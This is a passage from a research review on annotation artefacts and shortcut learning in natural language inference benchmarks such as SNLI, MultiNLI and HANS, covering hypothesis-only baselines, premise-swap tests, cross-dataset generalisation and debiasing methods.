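The scores were probably too high, then, but the gains between models came disproportionately from the Hard examples. From DAM to DIIN, accuracy on SNLI rose by 1.8 points overall, by 1.0 on the Easy examples and by 3.3 on the Hard ones. The Hard third of the test set contributed 0.33 × 3.3 = 1.1 of the 1.8 points. On MultiNLI the Hard examples contributed a larger share, about 3.8 of the 5.0 points on the matched set and 3.9 of the 4.4 on the mismatched set. On the mismatched set ESIM was half a point worse than DAM on Easy examples, so its whole improvement came from the Hard ones.

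Reweighted as above, the gain from DAM to the newer DIIN grows from 1.8 to 2.5 points on SNLI, from 5.0 to 6.3 on matched MultiNLI and from 4.4 to 5.8 on mismatched MultiNLI. By this estimate, the benchmarks slightly understated the difference between the two models. If the clues had driven progress, DIIN should have improved mainly where the clues help, and the benchmarks would have overstated the difference.

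Some of this is a ceiling effect. DAM already got 92.4 percent of SNLI's Easy examples right, so there was little left to gain. DIIN removed a similar share of DAM's errors on SNLI's Easy and Hard examples, 13 and 11 percent. On MultiNLI it removed a larger share on Hard than on Easy, 19 percent against 16 for the matched set and 19 against 8 for the mismatched set. Neither measure is evidence that DIIN's lead came from the clues.

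Other pairs of models also differ more on Hard than on SNLI as a whole. Vu and colleagues compared BiMPM, which matches the two sentences word by word, with a simple network that encodes each sentence separately. BiMPM was more accurate by 4.9 points on SNLI as a whole (86.4 percent against 81.5) and by 11.6 on Hard (72.6 against 61.0). Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned for a particular task. It scored 91.7 percent on SNLI and 82.7 on the original Hard set, while InferSent scored 84.5 and 69.3. That is a gain of 7.2 points overall and 13.4 on Hard, which implies a gain of about 4 points on Easy.

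The gap between the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI has narrowed but not closed. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a sample of 276 Easy and 285 Hard examples. It scored 98.9 percent on the Easy examples and 83.1 percent on the Hard ones.

### Other reasons for low Hard scores

A gap between Easy and Hard means that full models tend to fail on the same examples as the hypothesis-only model. Both kinds of model might be using the same clues, but those examples might also be mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

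Vu and colleagues checked the labels of 527 SNLI test pairs by hand, 176 of them Hard. They judged the label wrong for 7 percent of the entailments, 16 percent of the contradictions and 2 percent of the neutral pairs in the whole sample, compared with 6, 10 and 1 percent among the Hard pairs. Mislabelling was therefore no more common among the Hard pairs, and it affected too few of them, roughly 6 percent, to produce a gap of 20 points. The Hard pairs also resembled the rest in content. Vu and colleagues tagged the sample for what each pair required, such as generalising, spotting a different entity or using knowledge of the world, and found no significant difference. They did find a few when they used automatic tags on the whole test set, but these were small. For example, antonyms occur in 10 percent of Hard pairs and 9 percent of all pairs.

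Ambiguity is harder to rule out. *MERGE* (2025) found high annotator disagreement in about two-thirds of the 30 SNLI and MultiNLI problems that every model in its comparison got wrong. In one, a man and a lady "sign copies of books for people", and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote, but the premise doesn't establish that the book is their latest. Disagreement of this kind clearly lowers models' scores. But these are problems that full models failed, and ambiguity may be no more common among the examples that fastText failed.

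GPT-4o's scores give some reason to think that the Hard examples are harder in themselves. Ignatev and colleagues did not fine-tune it on SNLI, and it scored 96.3 percent on the Easy sample and 85.6 percent on the Hard one, a gap of 10.7 points. This is only suggestive, because GPT-4o's original training data may have included SNLI, or it may have learned to use similar clues from other text. But the gap is a reason not to attribute all of RoBERTa's 15.8-point gap to clues learned from SNLI's training data.

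Liu and colleagues ran an experiment whose results these alternatives cannot easily explain, because it changed the training data but not the test examples. They compared removing every training example that contained a give-away phrase with removing the same number of examples at random, keeping the same mix of labels. For testing, they built a stricter hard set, in which every give-away phrase in the hypothesis points to a wrong label.

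At one setting, which kept 44 percent of SNLI's training data, InferSent scored 56.0 percent on the hard set after random removal and 61.5 after targeted removal of the give-away phrases. The second score was also higher than the 58.9 it got with all the training data. On the corresponding easy set, it scored 96.9 after random removal and 86.4 after targeted removal. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models at four settings, and on SNLI the targeted removal gave the higher hard-set score all twelve times. Mislabelled or ambiguous test examples would have hurt both versions of a model equally, so the models that read both sentences must have been using the clues.

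### Changing the premise

A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and its clues but give the model a different premise. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with 300 SNLI test examples. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, because these were likely to contain clues. One researcher rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

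One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a lush green field, so the hypothesis contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer both times.

The full RoBERTa model usually changed its answer to the correct one. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on 50 examples for each change of label.

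| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73 percent. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16 percent on the same examples, so the new premises did not introduce obvious clues. Srikanth and Rudinger made another 300 examples for a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely and the model has to decide which. RoBERTa got 75 to 76 percent of those right. They concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that full models might ignore the premise, but not proof that they do.

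The results don't rule out some reliance on artefacts. RoBERTa scored 91 percent on the ordinary SNLI test set, 18 points more than on the edited examples. It did worst, at 42 percent, when the new premise turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailment. Workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a motive or some other detail, and the model may have continued to treat that detail as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed it. The 42 percent is based on only 50 examples and is imprecise by about 7 points either way, but it is far below the other five figures.

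Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They took the examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the model changed its answer. After the swap, the right answer is nearly always "neutral". "The other men were shuffled around" follows from "The other men shuffled", but not from "The dog barked". A check of 50 swapped pairs from MultiNLI found no exceptions.

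SNLI failed this check, because "neutral" was the correct label for only 70 percent of its swapped pairs. Its premises are all photo captions about similar people and activities, and its annotators assumed that both sentences described the same scene. A random caption about a man at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about somebody walking over rough ground. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out for this reason.

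Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47 to 82 percent of the time when they lost the premise that had justified "entailment" or "contradiction". T5-large, for example, kept its answer in 28.5 percent of cases. Models trained on RTE, an older and much smaller inference dataset, changed their answers 97 to 100 percent of the time. The best hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by about 26 points on MultiNLI and by 10.5 on RTE, so models relied less on the premise where the hypothesis held stronger clues. This pattern did not hold for other tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model answers questions about a passage or reports that the passage has no answer, partial-input baselines were very strong, but full models changed their answers about 98 percent of the time.

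The two studies test models differently, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises contain evidence for another label, which can outweigh a clue in the hypothesis. A random premise contains no evidence either way, so nothing counters the clue. A model that uses both sentences but relies too heavily on the clue would do fairly well on the first test and poorly on the second, which matches the results. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies also used different datasets.

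Ignatev and colleagues studied the same question by replacing every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa then scored 51.4 percent on the Easy sample and 28.1 percent on the Hard one. Elazar and colleagues object to tests that delete the premise, because a model trained on both sentences may behave strangely on input unlike anything in its training data. Their objection partly applies to this replacement premise too, but the premise is equally odd for both samples, so only the clues in the hypotheses can explain the 23-point difference.

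These results don't show how much the clues add to a benchmark score. Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large with randomly paired sentences added to the data under the label "neutral". On their test, the retrained model changed its answer 99.7 percent of the time, up from 71.5, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3 percent. The clues may still have contributed to that accuracy. Random premises share few words with the hypothesis, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test by detecting the low overlap. The retrained model could have learned to answer "neutral" for unrelated sentences while still using the clues for related ones, which make up nearly all the pairs in the benchmark.

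*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to language-model judges that have to locate the error in the record of an AI agent's work. The test moves a cue elsewhere in the record but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue.

### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two artificial datasets to show this. For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis now occurs once with each label, so no hypothesis-only model can beat chance, but a model that also sees the premise can label every example correctly by reading the label there.

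A premise-only model would catch that trick, so their second dataset splits the answer between the sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

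Each code word occurs once with every label, but any pair of them determines the label. If the code words are the only information, neither sentence alone is enough to beat chance, but a model that reads both can score 100 percent without understanding English.

Feng and colleagues then found a milder version of this in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model, based on the pretrained language model BERT, scored 70.1 percent. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6 percent. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which are the ones that would count as Hard. In one of these, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and the extra noun is "camera". Captions in the training data that end in "camera" often describe a smiling child, and a hypothesis about crying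 contradicts them, so the model can find the right label without comparing "smiling" with "crying".

This makes the Hard examples weaker evidence about gains. They are hard for a classifier that sees only hypotheses, but they can still contain shortcuts that involve both sentences, and a newer model might score higher by exploiting those shortcuts better. One obvious candidate is word overlap, which a later test set called HANS targets. Ignatev and colleagues ranked hypotheses by how many words and phrases they shared with the premise. This crude method was right more often on the Hard sample (44.6 percent) than on the Easy one (39.1 percent), but each sample had fewer than 300 examples, so the difference could be chance.

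They also wrote 200 artificial pairs in which word overlap doesn't help. "The girl who greets the dog laughs" entails that the girl laughs but not that the dog laughs, though both hypotheses take all their words from the premise. The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 65.5 percent on these pairs, where guessing would score 50. So the 3.3 points that DIIN gained over DAM on Hard did not come from better use of clues in the hypothesis, but some could still have come from better use of other shortcuts.

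### Which correlations count as artefacts

Tests of this sort depend on some idea of what a model should ignore. Gardner and colleagues strictly define an artefact as any correlation between a single word and a label, which means a model should ignore a great many such correlations.

At the threshold of their significance test, a z of about 5, a word that occurs n times in SNLI counts as an artefact if its share of one label exceeds

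1/3 + 5 × √( (2/9) / n ).

The cut-off is 57 percent for a word that occurs 100 times but 36 percent for one that occurs 10,000 times, which is barely above the one-third expected by chance. Common words such as "to" and "for" therefore qualify even though they are weak clues.

Gardner and colleagues showed that such words affect models anyway. They tested ALBERT, another pretrained language model, after fine-tuning on SNLI, by giving it a single word as one sentence and leaving the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points, which they attributed to RTE's much smaller size. They warn that a model may treat a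 word differently in a real sentence. But the contrast between SNLI and RTE resembles the one Elazar and colleagues found between MultiNLI and RTE using a quite different method.

Eisenstein objects that a word's correlation with the label, or lack of it, doesn't show whether the label depends on that word. "Pizza" may predict a favourable review, but replacing it with "sushi" in a given sentence would not change the label. If favourable and unfavourable reviews use "is" and "isn't" equally often, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses the meaning. Gardner's test would flag "pizza" but not "isn't" or "delicious". Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though replacing them leaves it unchanged.

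That advice is less helpful for SNLI, where many clues do matter to the label. Joshi and colleagues point out that words like "not" are correlated with the label, which Gardner and colleagues would not allow, and that replacing these words changes the label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky trace part of the disagreement to the word "spurious", which researchers use for correlations with no apparent reason, for correlations that fail on other data, and for all correlations with single words. "Cat" as a sign of contradiction is spurious in the first sense, but researchers disagree about "not". Although Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default assumptions, they argue that problems arise when a model has to decide without enough information. For example, they gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model classified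 the review as favourable with 99.99 percent confidence, though nobody could tell from that sentence. They would rather let models abstain in such cases.

An NLI model can abstain by choosing the label "neutral", so default assumptions do little to justify keeping the prediction "contradiction" after an unrelated premise has replaced the original. That prediction is an error under any of the three definitions, and researchers can count such errors without first agreeing on a list of artefacts.

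## Do inference gains carry over to other test sets?

The Hard examples come from the same workers as the rest of each dataset, so testing models on data from another source is a stronger check on the gains. Some researchers have built artificial test sets to check for one suspected shortcut, and others have trained a model on one inference dataset and tested it on another.

### Three word-overlap rules

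McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but it gives the same answer, wrongly, when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around this rule and two narrower versions of it.

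| Rule | A premise entails any hypothesis that is | Premise on which it fails | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of its words, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of it, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

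The training examples in MultiNLI favor these rules. Among the 392,702 examples, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89 percent of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

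HANS has 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. Each rule has ten templates, and "entailment" is the correct label for five of them. The vocabulary consists mostly of people (doctors, lawyers, senators) and things any of them could do to any other, so no hypothesis is implausible in itself. Every verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern that HANS uses it in. Because "neutral" and "contradiction" are hard to tell apart in such sentences, both count as "not entailed", so guessing scores 50 percent.

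McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and only BERT is pretrained. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two average columns are calculated from their results.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed (average) | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS (average) |
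|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time on HANS. ESIM's five-point lead over DAM on MultiNLI disappeared, and SPINN, the weakest model on MultiNLI, did better than either on the non-entailed half of HANS. BERT's lead partly carried over, but unevenly. It correctly rejected entailment 39 percent of the time for pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but never when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

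People don't make this kind of error. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76 percent on a sample of HANS, well below the 92 percent that an earlier study measured on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But they were about equally accurate on entailed (75 percent) and non-entailed pairs (77 percent). Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

Failing HANS is weak evidence about whether a model's MultiNLI score is too high. Only 0.07 percent of MultiNLI's training examples contradict the lexical overlap rule. If the proportion is the same in the test set, a model that learned to label all such examples correctly would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point. A looser version of the rule, for hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise, could affect the score more, but HANS does not test it.

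McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to the MultiNLI training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100 percent in every category, while its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. BERT's architecture had therefore not been the obstacle. DAM, which does not represent word order, reached only 26 percent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, as expected, and lost six points on MultiNLI.

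BERT could have memorised the templates, so another experiment left some of them out of the training data. The training still carried over to some of the missing templates. BERT distinguished "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" from sentences with "probably", scoring 96 percent on the entailed pairs and 84 percent on the others. But when the entailed passive sentences were left out, it got none of them right, probably because it had learned from the non-entailed passives in its training data that passives are never entailments. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

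### How much HANS scores vary between training runs

These HANS scores come from one training run per model, which is a serious limitation. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of the pretrained network.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
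|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, not entailed: lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |

Two runs that differ by at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI can differ by 50 points on one part of HANS. Accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0 to 66 percent. On MultiNLI, pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples on average, so comparing their individual answers there would not have revealed the difference either.

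McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit the training data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. In that work, the runs that did well on the lexical overlap pairs lie in one "basin", a region of possible weights with low training error, and the runs that failed lie in another, with a ridge of higher error between them. MultiNLI has too few contradicting examples to favour one basin over the other.

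A small difference between two models on HANS may therefore be due to chance. BERT's first result on the lexical overlap pairs, 16 percent, was one standard deviation below the average of the 100 runs. Its lead over DAM and ESIM on those pairs is less likely to be due to chance, since even the worst run scored 5 percent, while the other two models each scored 1 percent.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

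HANS covers a narrow set of sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) used ordinary datasets instead in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. They trained six models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested each on the other dataset and on the rule-generated SICK. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models, with the drop from the score on the dataset used for training in brackets. BiLSTM-max encodes each sentence separately, and ELMo is a pretrained language model slightly older than BERT.

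| Model | SNLI to SNLI | SNLI to MultiNLI | SNLI to SICK | MultiNLI to MultiNLI | MultiNLI to SNLI | MultiNLI to SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 (30.4) | 54.5 (31.6) | 73.1 | 63.8 (9.3) | 54.1 (19.0) |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 (28.8) | 54.3 (33.7) | 76.8 | 66.4 (10.4) | 47.9 (28.9) |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 (24.4) | 56.7 (31.9) | 80.2 | 69.1 (11.1) | 51.4 (28.8) |
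| BERT | 90.4 | 75.5 (14.9) | 56.9 (33.5) | 84.0 | 80.4 (3.6) | 55.0 (29.0) |
| Gain, BiLSTM-max to BERT | 4.3 | 19.8 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 0.9 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that most models could not generalise, and the models' accuracy on other test sets supports this. But BERT's lead over BiLSTM-max grew when models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI were tested on the other dataset. With training on SNLI, the lead was 4.3 points on SNLI and 19.8 on MultiNLI. With training on MultiNLI, it was 10.9 points on MultiNLI and 16.6 on SNLI. Each benchmark's own test set therefore understated how much better BERT was on the other.

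The drops in brackets are partly misleading because the datasets differ in difficulty. BERT loses only 3.6 points from MultiNLI to SNLI partly because SNLI is the easier test. A fairer comparison keeps the test set the same and changes the training data. On SNLI, BERT scored 90.4 percent after training on SNLI and 80.4 percent after training on MultiNLI, a loss of 10 points. On MultiNLI, it lost 8.5 points when trained on SNLI instead. BiLSTM-max lost about twice as much, 22.3 points on SNLI and 17.4 on MultiNLI.

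SICK is much less informative about gains, because none of the scores in the table beats its majority baseline of 57 percent. Different labelling conventions partly explain the low scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK mostly reserves "contradiction" for logical contradictions, whereas SNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences described the same scene. A model that correctly learned SNLI's convention would lose points for applying it to SICK. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which trains models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tests them on six other datasets, removes all the neutral examples to avoid such conflicts.

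SNLI and MultiNLI share artefacts as well as conventions, so a shortcut learned on one could also work on the other. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, checked this by training a hypothesis-only model on one dataset and testing it on others. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random example with a given label above a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

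| Hypothesis-only model trained on | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| MultiNLI | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The clues carry over in a weaker form between SNLI and MultiNLI, and even to SICK. They are useless or slightly misleading on JOCI, where a program generated the hypotheses. Some of BERT's 19.8-point gain could therefore come from better use of shared clues, but probably not much, because those clues are weak on the new dataset.

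A more recent comparison gave a similar result. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI three times each. RoBERTa was 4.2 points more accurate on SNLI (84.3 percent against 80.1), close to the 3.8-point gap that Liu and colleagues had measured on MultiNLI itself. On HANS, the gap was 22 points (74.5 percent against 52.4). Chance variation between training runs cannot explain a gap that large, because even taking the best score on each part of HANS from 100 earlier BERT runs gives an average of only 65 percent.

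### Training against the artefacts

If artefacts hold models back on other data, training that discourages their use should help there. Zhang and colleagues tried this by giving more weight to the examples whose labels are hard to guess from the hypothesis. For an example with hypothesis h and label y, the weight is

w = 1 / P(y | h),

where P(y | h) is the probability of the correct label given the hypothesis alone. Suppose that 90 percent of hypotheses like h are contradictions, 6 percent neutral and 4 percent entailments. After weighting, each label has a total of 0.90/0.90 = 0.06/0.06 = 0.04/0.04 = 1, so the hypothesis no longer favours any of them. This achieves the balance that Gururangan and colleagues had recommended without new sentences.

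P(y | h) has to be estimated, and a small error matters a great deal when it is close to zero. An example with an estimate of 0.001 would count a thousand times. Zhang and colleagues therefore used

w = 1 / [(1 − ε) P(y | h) + ε],

which limits that weight to about 91 when ε is 0.01. A larger ε makes the weights more equal and leaves more of the artefact in place. They obtained the estimates from BERT, splitting the training data into ten parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other nine. They then trained DIIN on the weighted data. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

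| Trained on | ε | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | no weights | 87.0 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| | 0.1 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| | 0.01 | 78.9 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 46.2 |
| MultiNLI | no weights | 68.5 | 76.2 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| | 0.1 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| | 0.02 | 61.4 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 |

Accuracy improved on the datasets whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label, but usually only slightly. The one large gain, over 7 points, was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, the pairing in which the clues had been misleading. On SICK, the gains were below 2 points, and the best score barely beat the majority baseline.

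Accuracy fell whenever the test set was SNLI or MultiNLI, even when the model had trained on the other one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model losing clues that are useful on both. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because with ε at 0.02 accuracy also fell on MultiNLI's Hard examples, where the clues are of little help, from 66.2 to 62.2 percent. The weighting may have made training less effective in general by giving a small number of examples so much influence. On SNLI's Hard examples, however, accuracy rose from 73.8 percent to as much as 76.0 percent.

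Besides removing training examples with give-away phrases, Liu and colleagues tried adversarial training. They added a second classifier to InferSent that predicts the label from only the network's internal representation of the hypothesis. They trained this classifier to predict as well as possible, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail and keep the representation useful for the inference task. In a further version, they gave extra weight to examples with give-away phrases when training the second classifier, and to examples without them when training the main classifier.

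| InferSent trained on SNLI | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Examples with the strongest clues removed | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial training with extra weights | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The last version nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard, but it lost 3.6 points on the full test set. "Hard" is the stricter hard set, where a model that ignores the give-away phrases scores higher even if it is no better at inference. A test on another dataset could have shown whether the model had improved at inference or only learned to ignore those phrases, but Liu and colleagues tested only on SNLI and MultiNLI.

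Ravuru and Srivastava did test on other data. Their best method for HANS was a variant of "product of experts", which first trains a simple model on the suspected clues alone. While the main model trains, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the main model has little to learn from examples that can be solved from the clues alone. The simple model is then discarded. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6. Both models appeared to rely less on the shortcut that HANS tests for, but their accuracy on SNLI, a separate dataset of ordinary sentences, stayed within 0.2 points of their earlier scores.

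### Large language models and disputed labels

After 2020, developers of large language models mostly stopped reporting NLI results. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the old tests were still informative. They ran six models on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, Adversarial NLI (which people wrote to defeat earlier models) and αNLI, where the model picks the more plausible explanation for two events. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and two larger Mixtral models. None had been fine-tuned for the task, but each prompt included a few solved examples.

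Without any solved examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example improved the scores considerably, but adding more than about ten helped little. With examples, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones on every dataset but αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama was already close to the top score. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models of their own and compared their scores with and without test examples whose text overlapped with the training data. The difference was negligible, so memorised test data probably did not produce these results.

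They then read 40 of the MultiNLI examples that the largest Llama had got wrong, and found all of them open to interpretation to some degree. One premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", with the hypothesis "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The official label is "neutral", because there could have been a third campaign. The model answered "entailment", as did 66 of 100 people. All 100 BERT runs also missed the official label on this pair.

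The 100 opinions come from ChaosNLI, a 2020 collection of 100 new labels for each of about 1,500 examples from SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI. Its makers picked examples on which annotators tended to disagree. The most popular answer differs from the official label for 32 percent of the MultiNLI examples and 25 percent of the SNLI examples. Scoring models against the most popular answer instead of the official label changes the gains between them. The figures below are in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Madaan and colleagues report.

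| Smaller and larger model | Examples from | Gain on official labels | Gain on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | MultiNLI | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| | SNLI | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B | MultiNLI | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| | SNLI | 15.4 | 19.7 |

The official labels understated the larger model's lead in all four comparisons. The larger models agreed with the majority of people more often, and they lost points where the official label differed from the majority's choice. This effect must be much smaller on the complete datasets, because most of their examples are less disputed.

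Even the majority label is a doubtful standard when people split 48 to 40, as they did on one MultiNLI example. Madaan and colleagues therefore also compared the probability each model gave each label with the share of people who chose it. Larger models matched people's answers more closely, but two separate groups of people matched each other far more closely than any model matched either group. So a model with high accuracy on disputed examples would still have room to improve.

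### Scores and shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

SNLI leaves little room to measure progress. BERT scored 90.4 percent in 2018 and RoBERTa 91.7 in 2020. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and reached 91.6. The much smaller ELECTRA-small gets 89.3, according to *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Some researchers now skip the dataset, and *MorphNLI* (2025) omits it as not demanding enough. There is more room on MultiNLI and HANS, where RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning scores 87 percent and 74.5 percent, but all these models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

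The old shortcuts are still detectable in models of this kind. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept ten that were clearly associated with a label, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and hypothesis length. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probabilities moved. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Three of the patterns that signalled "contradiction" to BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. Neither model used one pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it is strongly associated with a label in the data. The measured effects are upper limits, because a rewrite often removes several patterns at once.

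The evidence for larger models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B, among others, on inferences involving metaphors and found that accuracy tended to be higher when the two sentences shared more wording. The models could be using the lexical overlap rule. But the study measured overlap by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. That count also grows with sentence length, so accuracy may differ because long sentences are harder.

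*MERGE* replaced single expressions in SNLI and MultiNLI problems without changing the reasoning required, and tested both fine-tuned models and prompted language models on the resulting variants. A model's accuracy on the original problems was roughly equal to the share of problems for which it solved about half of the variants. Scores were lower under a stricter standard, such as solving nearly all the variants of a problem. Both kinds of model therefore still depend on the particular wording, though this test does not identify which words matter.

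New datasets can also contain the old word-overlap artefact. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that only measures word overlap. The rule assigns "entailment" to the highest overlap, "contradiction" to a middling amount and "neutral" to the lowest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57 percent on the unfiltered data, 54 percent on the filtered standard version and 40 percent on the hard version.

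## The hypothesis-only test on language models and on data they write

Language models write text faster and more cheaply than crowd workers, and researchers now use them to produce datasets. The text they write may contain patterns that give away the labels, as the text written by SNLI's crowd workers did. Researchers also test language models on datasets, usually without training them on the dataset in question, so the models have less opportunity to learn its clues. But their extensive knowledge of the world can let them answer without part of the input.

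### Hypotheses written by language models

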